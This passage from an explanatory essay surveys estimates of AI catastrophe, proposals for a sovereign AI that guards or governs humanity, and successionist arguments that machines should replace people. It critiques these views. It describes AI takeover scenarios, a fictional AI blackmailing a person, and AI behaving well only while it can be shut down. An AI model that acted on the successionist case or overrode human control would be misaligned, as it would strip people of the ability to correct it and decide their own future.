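| Hubinger | AI could kill all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
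| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

These numbers measure different things. Tegmark's is about losing control, which some people might survive, and assumes a race with no restrictions, while Hubinger's is about death within ten years. Someone could consistently accept both and still think governments will prevent the race Tegmark describes.

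The wording of a survey question can strongly affect estimates of this risk. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a comparable loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the chance that this happens *because people cannot control AI*, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so they may not have contradicted themselves individually, but a group with well-founded estimates should not give that pattern.

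Part of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. If you give each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each it has 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each only 3 per cent. People who differ modestly on each premise can therefore reach very different estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method with six premises in 2021 and estimated about 5 per cent by 2070, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky distrusts the method because he thinks people who split a claim into many steps tend to assign each step too low a probability and overlook other ways the outcome could come about, which can make almost anything look unlikely.

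Nielsen takes the risk seriously but calls the concept of a probability of doom "badly misleading". Unlike the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on whether people build the machine and how. He became frustrated with people at AI companies who quoted their probability of doom as if their own choices had no effect on it. He also thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is so hard, and that many people choose a side based on what their friends believe.

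The estimates do show that several people who know the technology well do not regard the danger as negligible, and that Hubinger could work at Anthropic while putting the chance of everyone dying within a decade above one in ten. Even very imprecise estimates can matter for policy. Nobody would license a power station with even a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth, which is the superforecasters' figure, so a regulator would reach the same decision whether they trusted that estimate or one as high as 95 per cent.

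## The view that a God-like AI could guard or govern humanity well

Some people would welcome a machine that nobody could overrule. They think a wise and powerful one could end disease and poverty and remove dangers that humanity can't remove by itself. Few of them think that just any superintelligence would do this. They accept that carelessly chosen goals could be fatal, so their hopes depend on someone learning to give a machine good goals.

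An AI that guarded humanity would stop people from destroying themselves and otherwise leave them alone. One that governed would also make laws and share out resources. The case for guarding is stronger, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but people agree far less about how to live.

### Why humanity might need a guard

Countries often do things that all of them would prefer nobody did. If two rivals could each build a terrible weapon, both might prefer that neither did. But each is safer with the weapon, whatever the other does, so both build it. A treaty would help only if each could trust the other not to cheat. A machine that could watch both countries and stop either from building the weapon would give them the outcome they both wanted.

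In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) worried more about small groups. He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that we are becoming less able to spot the danger in time. He asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they teamed up with terrorists, now or in a couple of decades.

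Some invented numbers show how quickly this could become serious. Suppose 100 groups are able to kill everyone, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. Humanity then has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next 200 years. With 1,000 such groups the chance falls to about 14 per cent, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. Policing has to work on every group every year, even though any single group is extremely unlikely to act.

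If the danger were that great, even a risky guard would be worth having. With 1,000 groups, people would do better to install a machine that had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone at the start but otherwise kept them safe. This comparison assumes that people can't reduce the danger in other ways, such as restricting the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel thinks such restrictions would fail because some countries would ignore them. Anyone more hopeful than he is about treaties has much less reason to want a machine in charge.

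Supporters also point to the diseases such a machine could cure. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from illnesses that far more advanced medicine might prevent. If a good superintelligence could develop that medicine, delaying the machine would lead to many more deaths.

### What oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools leave to people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described four types of advanced AI, which leave people with different amounts of control:

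- An oracle only answers questions. People choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. People choose each command but leave the method to the machine.
- A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgement towards broad, long-range aims. Its makers choose the aims, and after that people decide only what the machine lets them decide.
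- A tool works like ordinary software and has no goals of its own, so every decision stays with its users.

The types differ in how they work, not in how powerful they are. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and Katja Grace noted in *Superintelligence 15*, her reading-group guide to the chapter, that an AI doing an office job on its own initiative would count as a sovereign. Bostrom thought that a powerful machine of one type could more or less do the work of the others, since you could ask an oracle for the blueprints of a sovereign. He doubted that a very powerful tool would remain a mere tool, because a strong enough search for solutions behaves much like pursuing a goal.

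An oracle is not obviously safer than a sovereign, because an oracle helps its owner, who could be a tyrant. In the discussion of Grace's guide, the science writer Clay Farris Naff argued that this danger "creates an incentive for some kinds of autonomy", such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. People who want a machine to guard or govern us usually want a sovereign for this reason.

A sovereign could still describe its plans before acting, so that people could object. But Grace argued that the future is too big to describe in full, so the machine would have to pick out the details that might bother people. If it were wrong about their values without knowing how, it wouldn't know which details to mention.

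### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) contains the most elaborate design for a benevolent sovereign AI. The paper explains what he would ask such a machine to do if he could solve the technical problems of building it. He now wants a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he understood the situation.

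The machine would try to work out humanity's collective volition, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more would lead Fred to box B. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes but would find a simpler way after another week's thought.

The third condition excludes desires that people reject in themselves. Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred, but believe that hatred never justifies killing and hope to become someone who hates nobody. Killing Steve would then not be part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky added the last condition because people change one another's minds, so the machine shouldn't predict what each person would come to think in isolation.

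The machine would act only where these improved wishes agreed strongly enough, which is why Yudkowsky called them coherent. He did not want a simple majority vote. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent.

He also wanted the machine to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, so it would be mostly a guard. For example, our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. The machine would then have good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, though this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

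Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the machine's first instructions. He thought the machine should first work out what sort of machine, law or constitution humanity would want, and then rewrite or replace itself to match. If it found no coherent answer, it should shut down. He hoped it would give people emergency help until they were wise enough to decide things safely by direct vote.

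Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers could cancel the project before the final launch, or ask a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no. They could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves, and they would have no special role after the launch.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan needed astounding breakthroughs, and proposed something he considered much easier to build. His AI Nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge force of robots. Its makers would give it these instructions:

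- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food and housing.
- Prevent technologies that would threaten its work.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Consider thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.
- Don't change those goals, and don't quickly become more intelligent.
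- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. He disliked the idea of being supervised, but he also disliked governments and accepted them because he expected armed gangs would be worse.

The Nanny would be more godlike than its name suggests. Goertzel called it mildly superhuman, but he meant perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, and apes can't overrule us. At the end, it would pass control to another AI, which people should have learned to design by then, rather than back to people. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a permanent version, which would stop dramatically superhuman AI from ever being built.

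Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at Yudkowsky's institute, objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the same problems as making a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny's main advantage is that it would give people more time to solve those problems, but if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, people would have to solve most of them before they could build a safe one.

### Tegmark's dictator and two gods

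Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI. In one, called the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that a machine is in charge. The machine studies human behaviour, brains and genes to work out what a human utopia would be, and then creates one.

The machine divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. A religious person can live under religious law in one sector, while someone else spends the week learning physics in the knowledge sector and the weekend in the hedonistic one. In every sector, the machine forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. It has ended disease, poverty and crime, but many people are still dissatisfied. Some want more children than it allows, and others find life hollow because humans no longer shape their collective future.

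Tegmark's protector god interferes much less. It prevents disasters but otherwise lets people run their own affairs, and it hides so well that they believe nobody else is in charge.

In the enslaved god scenario, people keep a superintelligence locked up and use its inventions. Bostrom would call this machine an oracle or a genie. It could make everyone rich, but only if the people who control it choose to use it that way. A few people in command of an obedient machine might also be as hard to overrule as the machine itself.

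| Design | What the machine does | Who sets its aims | Whether people can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Acts on wishes that humanity would share if it were wiser | Programmers choose the method, and humanity's predicted wishes supply the aims | Programmers can cancel it before launch; afterwards it stops if humanity's predicted wishes favour that |
| AI Nanny | Prevents dangerous technology, disease and shortages | Its makers | It hands over to another AI within 200 years |
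| Benevolent dictator | Runs the world openly, with different laws in different sectors | Its makers tell it to discover and create a human utopia | No |
| Protector god | Secretly prevents disasters | Its makers | No, and most people don't know it exists |
| Enslaved god | Invents things on request | Whoever holds it | Its holders can, as long as it stays locked up |

Tegmark's other nine scenarios include a gatekeeper, an AI that prevents rival superintelligences and does little else. In a libertarian utopia, people and machines respect each other's property, and in an egalitarian one, people share the wealth. In three scenarios, AI ends human rule: conquerors get rid of us, zookeepers keep a few of us, and descendants gently replace us, as our children would. In the last three, a surveillance state takes control, people give up advanced technology, or humanity destroys itself.

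### Banks's Culture and Hinton's mother

In his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks depicted in detail a society where people live well among God-like machines. The machines, called Minds, run enormous starships and artificial worlds. Nobody needs money or has to work. People live for centuries and spend their time on games, parties, art and travel. The Minds could easily read everyone's thoughts, but they consider it shameful to do so without permission, and they shun a ship that does it.

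Banks explained the Culture's politics in his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture". Anyone can propose a referendum, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. People can also leave, and one faction broke away when the Culture went to war.

The Minds and their allies are not always so respectful. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine working for the Culture's secret service blackmails a famous game-player into a mission that helps bring down a cruel empire. He never learns how much of this the service had planned. Many readers would like to live in the society Banks imagined, but he didn't show how its founders could have been sure that the machines they made would be kind.

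Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that engineers build machines with something like a mother's instinct to care. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, who can hardly bear to hear it cry. He thought a machine with this instinct would not want to remove the instinct, because it would not want people to die.

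Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such a machine. His comparison with a mother also fails in an important way, because a baby grows up to be her equal, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke at the same conference and rejected Hinton's comparison. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

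### Growiec's doubt about a good future under a machine

In January 2026 the Polish economist Jakub Growiec argued that for our future to be good, a superintelligence that had taken control would have to pursue Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks every simpler doctrine, religious or philosophical, eventually leads to results that people reject. The machine would have to keep improving its understanding of what humanity wants, because nobody can know this completely in advance.

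Yet Growiec couldn't imagine any path to such a machine. He also suspected that one of humanity's deepest wishes is to stay in control. If so, a machine that ruled us would go against that wish even if it ruled perfectly.

Growiec based this suspicion on the way people constantly try to increase their control over their surroundings. But he took his account of this behaviour from Omohundro and Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence, which treats control as a means to other ends. People who knew more might therefore give up control to a machine that served those ends better. His argument requires people to value control for its own sake. Many probably do, since they would rather make their own mistakes than have someone else live their lives correctly. But seeking control isn't evidence that they value it in this way, because they would also seek it if it were merely useful.

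### Whose wishes would count, and would they agree?

Even perfectly informed people might want incompatible things. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first prefers liberty to equality and equality to tradition. The second prefers equality to tradition and tradition to liberty, and the third prefers tradition to liberty and liberty to equality. Two-thirds of people then prefer liberty to equality, two-thirds prefer equality to tradition, and two-thirds prefer tradition to liberty. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though nobody has made a mistake.

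Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements depend on factual errors or bad reasoning that people would correct if they knew more and thought faster. He also expects kind wishes to reinforce each other more than hateful ones do. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. Where people still disagree, the machine can leave the question open.

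This reply works well for a machine that only guards humanity, because all three groups want to survive and the machine can protect them without choosing between liberty and tradition. It would be harder for a machine that governs to leave such questions open, because it has to enforce some laws and not others.

People might also agree on something cruel. Yudkowsky worried that 80 per cent of humanity might not care about fairness even after extrapolation, and might let anyone use a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. His remaining safeguard was the Last Judge, who could refuse to let the machine start. This gives one person a veto over the whole plan, although the plan was meant to avoid relying on any one person's morality.

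### Are people free if the machine leaves them alone?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. The master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave depends on his goodwill and has reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. By this standard, even the most considerate God-like AI would make everyone unfree, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose, even if it never did.

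Supporters can reply that someone with power over you doesn't dominate you if you control how they use it. Pettit himself gives the example of a man who wants to drink less and hands a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, telling her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she refuses to give it back immediately, she interferes with his choice, but she does so on his terms, and he can end the arrangement with a day's notice.

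A machine that people could dismiss at a year's notice would pass the same test. But people could then overrule it, though slowly, so it would not be fully God-like. Pettit's objection therefore applies only to machines that people can't dismiss, not to all very powerful ones.

Yudkowsky also imagined reducing the machine's power over people by having it set a few background rules that anyone could learn, much like laws of nature. Ageing limits what we can do, but it doesn't dominate us, because nobody decides whether we age. The comparison holds only if the machine can't change the rules at will.

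A supporter could also reject Pettit's definition and say that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Billions of people already live at the mercy of nuclear-armed foreign governments they cannot control. Someone who cares mainly about interference might gladly exchange those governments for one reliable machine.

### Would it preserve today's moral mistakes?

The moral objection to lock-in, where one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change, is that it could make moral mistakes permanent. If the slave-owners of 1800 had built a machine to enforce their values forever, slavery might never have ended. We are probably making serious moral mistakes too. Yudkowsky suggests our descendants might condemn practices such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

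He designed his plan to meet this objection. The machine would predict how our morality will develop and correct its rules in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". A machine that followed a fixed list of principles could not do this.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis found that prospect more frightening than lock-in. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. Yudkowsky accepted that a good future would contain things that horrify us. He thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A predicted future could therefore horrify us whether or not the machine had gone wrong, and a Last Judge might not be able to tell which was the case.

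A deadline and a narrower job limit the damage Goertzel's Nanny could do. One installed in 1811 would have had to hand over control by 2011. Before then, people could have abolished slavery and given women the vote on their own, because the Nanny's instructions restrict dangerous technology and its own conduct, not social reform. It would have been harder for them to change its judgment about which technologies were dangerous.

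### May anyone choose this for everyone?

Goertzel saw two ways to install a Nanny. The world's most powerful governments could cooperate, or one party could do it "without asking everybody else's permission". No company or country has an obvious right to install one alone, even with excellent intentions. Alexandr Wang rejects a "handover" of society to AI, and his objection would apply to either route.

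Yudkowsky agreed that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. To find fair instructions, he imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, but might accept advice to allow for their own mistakes and consult the wiser wishes of all humanity. He thought he should therefore follow that advice too.

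But Yudkowsky admitted that consulting humanity's wiser wishes is also a choice. A religious person may think that God's law settles how people should live, whatever they would want. Yudkowsky answers that if some scripture is true and convincing, people who knew more would discover this and the machine would act on it. That answer will satisfy only believers who trust human judgement to recognise the truth.

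Supporters could say that if humanity is likely to destroy itself, leaving it unguarded is also a decision made for everyone. They could add that a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency without permission. But people, unlike the patient, could vote on whether to have a guard. An emergency would excuse skipping the vote only if there were no time to hold one. Even then it would justify only a temporary guard, because people could decide about a permanent governor after the danger had passed.

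### A vote that people would regret

Suppose a referendum asks whether to put a treatment into everyone's drinking water that stops ageing but leaves people permanently unable to have children. It passes with 65 per cent of the vote, but the machine reliably predicts that 80 per cent of its supporters will regret their choice. Only 13 per cent of voters will have supported the treatment and still be glad of it, while the other 87 per cent voted against it or will wish they had.

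An oracle or an enslaved god would make this prediction only if someone asked, and its owner could keep the answer secret. A genie would bring about the result on command, though its makers could have it explain the consequences first. With a tool, people would have to run the forecast themselves and decide whether to believe it. In all these cases, humans could still make the mistake.

A machine following coherent extrapolated volition would probably stop the treatment. Yudkowsky wrote that our wiser selves would have reason to overrule an immediate decision we would predictably regret, and the machine would need less agreement to stop something than to impose it. He also guessed that the machine would harm us if it argued with us or showed us its reasoning, so people might never learn why the treatment didn't come.

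The AI Nanny's instructions conflict in this case. The treatment would help to abolish involuntary death, but the Nanny must not do anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Most people voted for the treatment, so they might oppose a ban. They might also oppose the treatment if they knew how they would feel later. Goertzel doesn't specify how much the Nanny should assume people know, or whether 65 per cent is a strong majority.

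The benevolent dictator could forbid the treatment everywhere, or protect the 35 per cent who voted against it by offering it only in a single sector, to people who chose to live there. The protector god would more likely arrange for the treatment to fail its safety trials, and people would still believe that their votes decided such matters.

In the Culture, the Minds would argue openly and then vote alongside everyone else, though they might also have manipulated the campaign. Hinton's motherly machine would have to decide how grown-up we are, because a mother stops a toddler from drinking bleach but usually lets an adult daughter make a bad marriage.

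People could protect themselves from most such mistakes without giving any machine the power to overrule them. Like Pettit's drinker, they could agree beforehand that an irreversible measure must pass two votes ten years apart, and that the machine's forecast must be published before the second. They would get the treatment if they still voted for it after that.

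## The view that machines should succeed us

Successionists believe that a machine with goals of its own might rightfully inherit the future, much as grown children do, and that people could be glad to have made it even if it never served them. People who hope for a machine guardian judge it by what it would do for humanity, a test that successionists think is too narrow.

Successionists disagree about what should happen to humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander reserves "true successionism" for the belief that AIs should take over by killing people or overriding their interests. He distinguishes this from the hope that AIs in control would serve people well, which is closer to Goertzel's view. Some well-known successionists fit neither description. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella opposes tormenting or destroying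 humans but accepts that digital species may replace humanity as we know it.

### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its central image, machines as humanity's children, in *Mind Children* (1988). People pass on culture as well as genes, and they increasingly store it outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Moravec argued that once machines could repair, copy and improve themselves without help, culture would no longer depend on humans. He expected the human race to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

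He welcomed this. When a person dies, their genes usually survive in relatives, but much of what they learned is lost. A machine mind could keep it. He also believed that machines would develop consciousness comparable with ours.

He thought the people alive at the time could live comfortably. In an interview with Dike Blair, he suggested taxing automated companies to pay for pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. This would work as long as a government could make the companies pay. If nobody could overrule the machines, the pension would depend on whether the machines chose to pay it.

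### De Garis's war over artilects

Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build artificial brains in Japan and China, was much less optimistic. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) he predicted that "artilects", short for artificial intellects, would become the main issue in global politics. He expanded the idea into a book, *The Artilect War* (2005), and later summarised it in a paper.

De Garis estimates that a human brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits a second (10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections carrying 10 bits a second). A hand-held computer that stored one bit on every atom could handle 10⁴⁰, and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many as a brain. He expected one-bit-per-atom storage by about 2020, but nobody has built such a computer. Like Kurzweil's calculation, this one measures processing speed, and de Garis admits that someone would still have to make the machine intelligent.

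In de Garis's *The Artilect War*, humanity splits over whether to build god-like machines, called artilects. Cosmists want to build them and treat the project as a scientist's religion. They want something greater than humans to explore the universe, because it has a trillion trillion stars and a human life lasts only 80 years. Terrans oppose this because artilects might come to see people as pests, and because the Cosmists would be gambling with everyone's lives. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains.

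De Garis expects war because the Terrans would certainly lose once the artilects existed, so they would have to attack before then. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He predicts billions of deaths by extending a graph of major wars, from 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War.

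De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the votes split between 60/40 and 40/60. He was torn himself. His slogan was "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?"

### Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". He urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or people augmented with AI, would inevitably succeed us, for four reasons:

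1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but the first doesn't show that restraint is impossible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, although no world government forbids it. Cloning people offers far less profit or military advantage than superintelligence would, so this is only a modest reason for doubt. Sutton's conclusion is also so broad that it would be true if people with computer chips in their brains ran the world in the year 3000.

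Sutton also gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record, though perhaps the best there has been, is far from perfect. He also sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes an event where he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might think of some of them as citizens.

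Sutton sometimes merges the argument that machine succession is inevitable with the argument that it is good. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But something can be inevitable and bad. De Garis, for example, thought artilects were coming and feared that his grandchildren would die in the war over them.

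The most sensible version of Sutton's inference is the practical claim that if nobody can prevent succession, people should spend their effort on making it go well. But they might still want to delay it, just as people take medicine even though they know they will eventually die.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's case is about what people should aim for, so it doesn't depend on inevitability. In June 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself".

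Some people who go to such events disagree. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling a symposium on the same theme that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism spreads because it relieves the unease that people who build AI feel about its danger. It lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. People can believe true things for comforting reasons, so this doesn't make successionism false, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement among AI researchers as evidence for it.

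### The moral argument

The strongest moral argument for succession has five premises:

1. Value lies in minds, in what they experience, know and do, and it makes no difference which species has them.
2. Machines could have minds of the kind that matters.
3. They could have far more of what matters than people do.
4. We should prefer the future that contains the most value.
5. That future is one in which machines replace us instead of living alongside us.

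The first premise is attractive. Hardly anyone would think it fine to torture a robot that could feel pain just because it had no DNA.

The third doesn't follow from intelligence alone. A professor's toothache matters no more than a child's, even though the professor knows more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives a better reason. Biology limits how long people live and how much joy they can feel. Machine minds might escape those limits, and there might be many more of them.

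The fourth premise depends on how we add up value. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each or a trillion digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. The machines would have ten times the total welfare (1 trillion against 100 billion) but only a tenth of the average. Someone who cares only about the total should choose the machines. *Eigenism* (2026) describes this as the logic by which utilitarians should "repeal and replace ourselves entirely". Many people see this conclusion as a reason to reject the logic.

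*Eigenism* replies that wellbeing has moral weight only when it is connected to a community, and that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to it. A vast population of AIs would then add little. But a hermit's suffering would also seem to count for less than a popular person's, which is an ugly consequence too.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Forethought suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space while AIs pursue the greatest possible value further away. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if people kept the Sun and its planets, the machines would give up at most one star in 100 billion. Even someone who cares only about total value would have almost no reason to get rid of us, though a God-like AI could still break the deal.

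### A society with nobody in it

The second premise could fail even if machines become superintelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society, more intricate than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". If value lies in experience, replacing humanity with that society would destroy everything of value.

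This could happen through ordinary competition. Slate Star Codex Abridged reports Bostrom's worry that conscious minds may not be the most economically productive kind. If unconscious machines do the same work more cheaply, they will gradually drive out the conscious ones, although nobody wants that.

Successionists can reply that consciousness probably comes from the way a brain processes information, so a machine that processed information in the same way would be conscious too. That seems reasonable for a faithful copy of a human brain, but a superintelligence might work quite differently. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, played chess well without being conscious. They expect that a superintelligence won't need consciousness either, though they stress that this is a guess.

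Or a successionist could deny that value requires experience. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. On a similar view, an unconscious machine that discovered every law of physics would have achieved something worthwhile. But anyone who holds this view has to accept that a library on a dead planet might be a better successor to us than living people.

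Consciousness wouldn't be enough either. A trillion conscious machines that were miserable would be worse than none.

### The people already here

Even if a machine would get more out of the future than we would, it might still have no right to take it. A family that would enjoy your house more than you do can't evict you for that reason. *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism* makes this objection, arguing that you and your descendants are allowed to keep living and holding power even if someone "proved" that something else was "more optimal".

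One commenter asked why the machines shouldn't then claim everything for themselves, whatever humans think is right. If everyone may favour their own side, the stronger side wins. The house example avoids this problem because it relies on a rule that protects whoever already lives there, and the machines would have to obey it too. The commenter's other point, that people could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights, is harder to answer. Everyone might willingly sell a little land or hand over a few decisions, yet nobody would have agreed to the final result.

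Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can refuse a voluntary change. Letting each person decline to merge with AI might not resolve this, because those who declined would live among far more powerful beings, which they may not have wanted either.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people are wrong to treat AIs as rivals. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, and that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture. But he uses "descendant" for anything that carries some of our features forward, including novels and computer viruses, so the word alone gives us no reason to step aside. One reader similarly objected that Hanson hadn't shown why anyone should care about such descendants.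 Hanson's own list of what makes descendants worth indulging includes doing the least harm to other descendants, and an AI that killed our grandchildren would do badly by that standard.

Patel had a simpler objection to comparing AIs with children. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. Parents try to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and he thought people should do the same with AI. Tegmark's scenario in which AIs gently replace us as our descendants also appeals only if the AIs have turned out well.

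### Is it just a preference for strength?

If the most intelligent beings always gain power and we should welcome whoever replaces us, then calling a successor "worthy" means little more than that it is able to win. A successionist who reasons this way would also have to welcome alien invaders if they were more intelligent than us.

Faggella's definition requires wisdom as well as power, so the charge doesn't straightforwardly apply to him. To test whether it applies to another successionist, we could ask them to choose between a machine that is conscious, kind and happy and a much more powerful one that is ruthless and feels nothing. A successionist who chooses the first has some standard other than strength. Choosing the second, or saying that the better machine is whichever one wins, would confirm the charge.

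### What would show that a successor was worthy

Before calling a particular machine worthy, a successionist would have to show that it was conscious, if value requires consciousness, and that its life was good. They would also have to show that it would treat existing people decently and keep pursuing worthwhile things once nobody could stop it. Faggella adds that it should be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. This last trait would be the easiest to check, at least in part, because people could watch the machine do it.

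Consciousness is much harder to test for. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed training an AI without any human writing about consciousness, then seeing whether it came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. The test would not work on today's language models, which have read thousands of stories about such things. If an isolated machine passed, that would be impressive, but it would show only that the machine could reason about minds. Other researchers have listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, so that people can inspect a machine's design instead of trusting what it writes. That is a better approach, but the theories disagree, and scientists developed them by studying humans and other animals.

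A trial period couldn't settle whether the machine's goals were good, because a machine that people can still switch off has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Faggella's standard, that you would gladly prefer the machine to decide the future, has a similar weakness. A superintelligence would probably be extremely persuasive, so it might make you glad to step aside whether or not it deserved to replace you.

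A successionist might say that none of this matters much, because a wiser machine would discover what is truly good. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that this view assumes there are moral truths, that reasoning can discover them, and that they would be good for humans if AIs applied them. It calls the case for moral truths "certainly not enough to stake the future of humanity on". Even if they exist, the machine would have to care about them, and the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to assume it would.

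Forethought sets a lower standard. Its essay argues that a future left to people would probably be far from ideal and that human values will change greatly anyway, so AIs that pursue the good need only do better than we would. That is a fair comparison, but people could also wait until they can test a successor properly. The Sun should last about another 5 billion years, so waiting 1,000 years would use one five-millionth of that time. Anyone who cares mainly about the value of the distant future should accept that delay for even a slightly better chance of choosing well.

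## The view that God-like AI is a myth

Everyone who fears a God-like AI, wants its protection or hopes it will succeed humanity assumes that someone could build one. Critics who call the idea a myth give two reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first is that AI will remain one technology among many, which people will adopt slowly and keep under control. The second is that the idea is religion or politics expressed in technical language.

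These reasons need different evidence. We can test the claim about technology by looking at what machines do and how quickly people put them to use. The claim about religion and politics concerns why people believe in God-like AI, so it could be true even if such a machine arrived next year.

### Kevin Kelly's five assumptions

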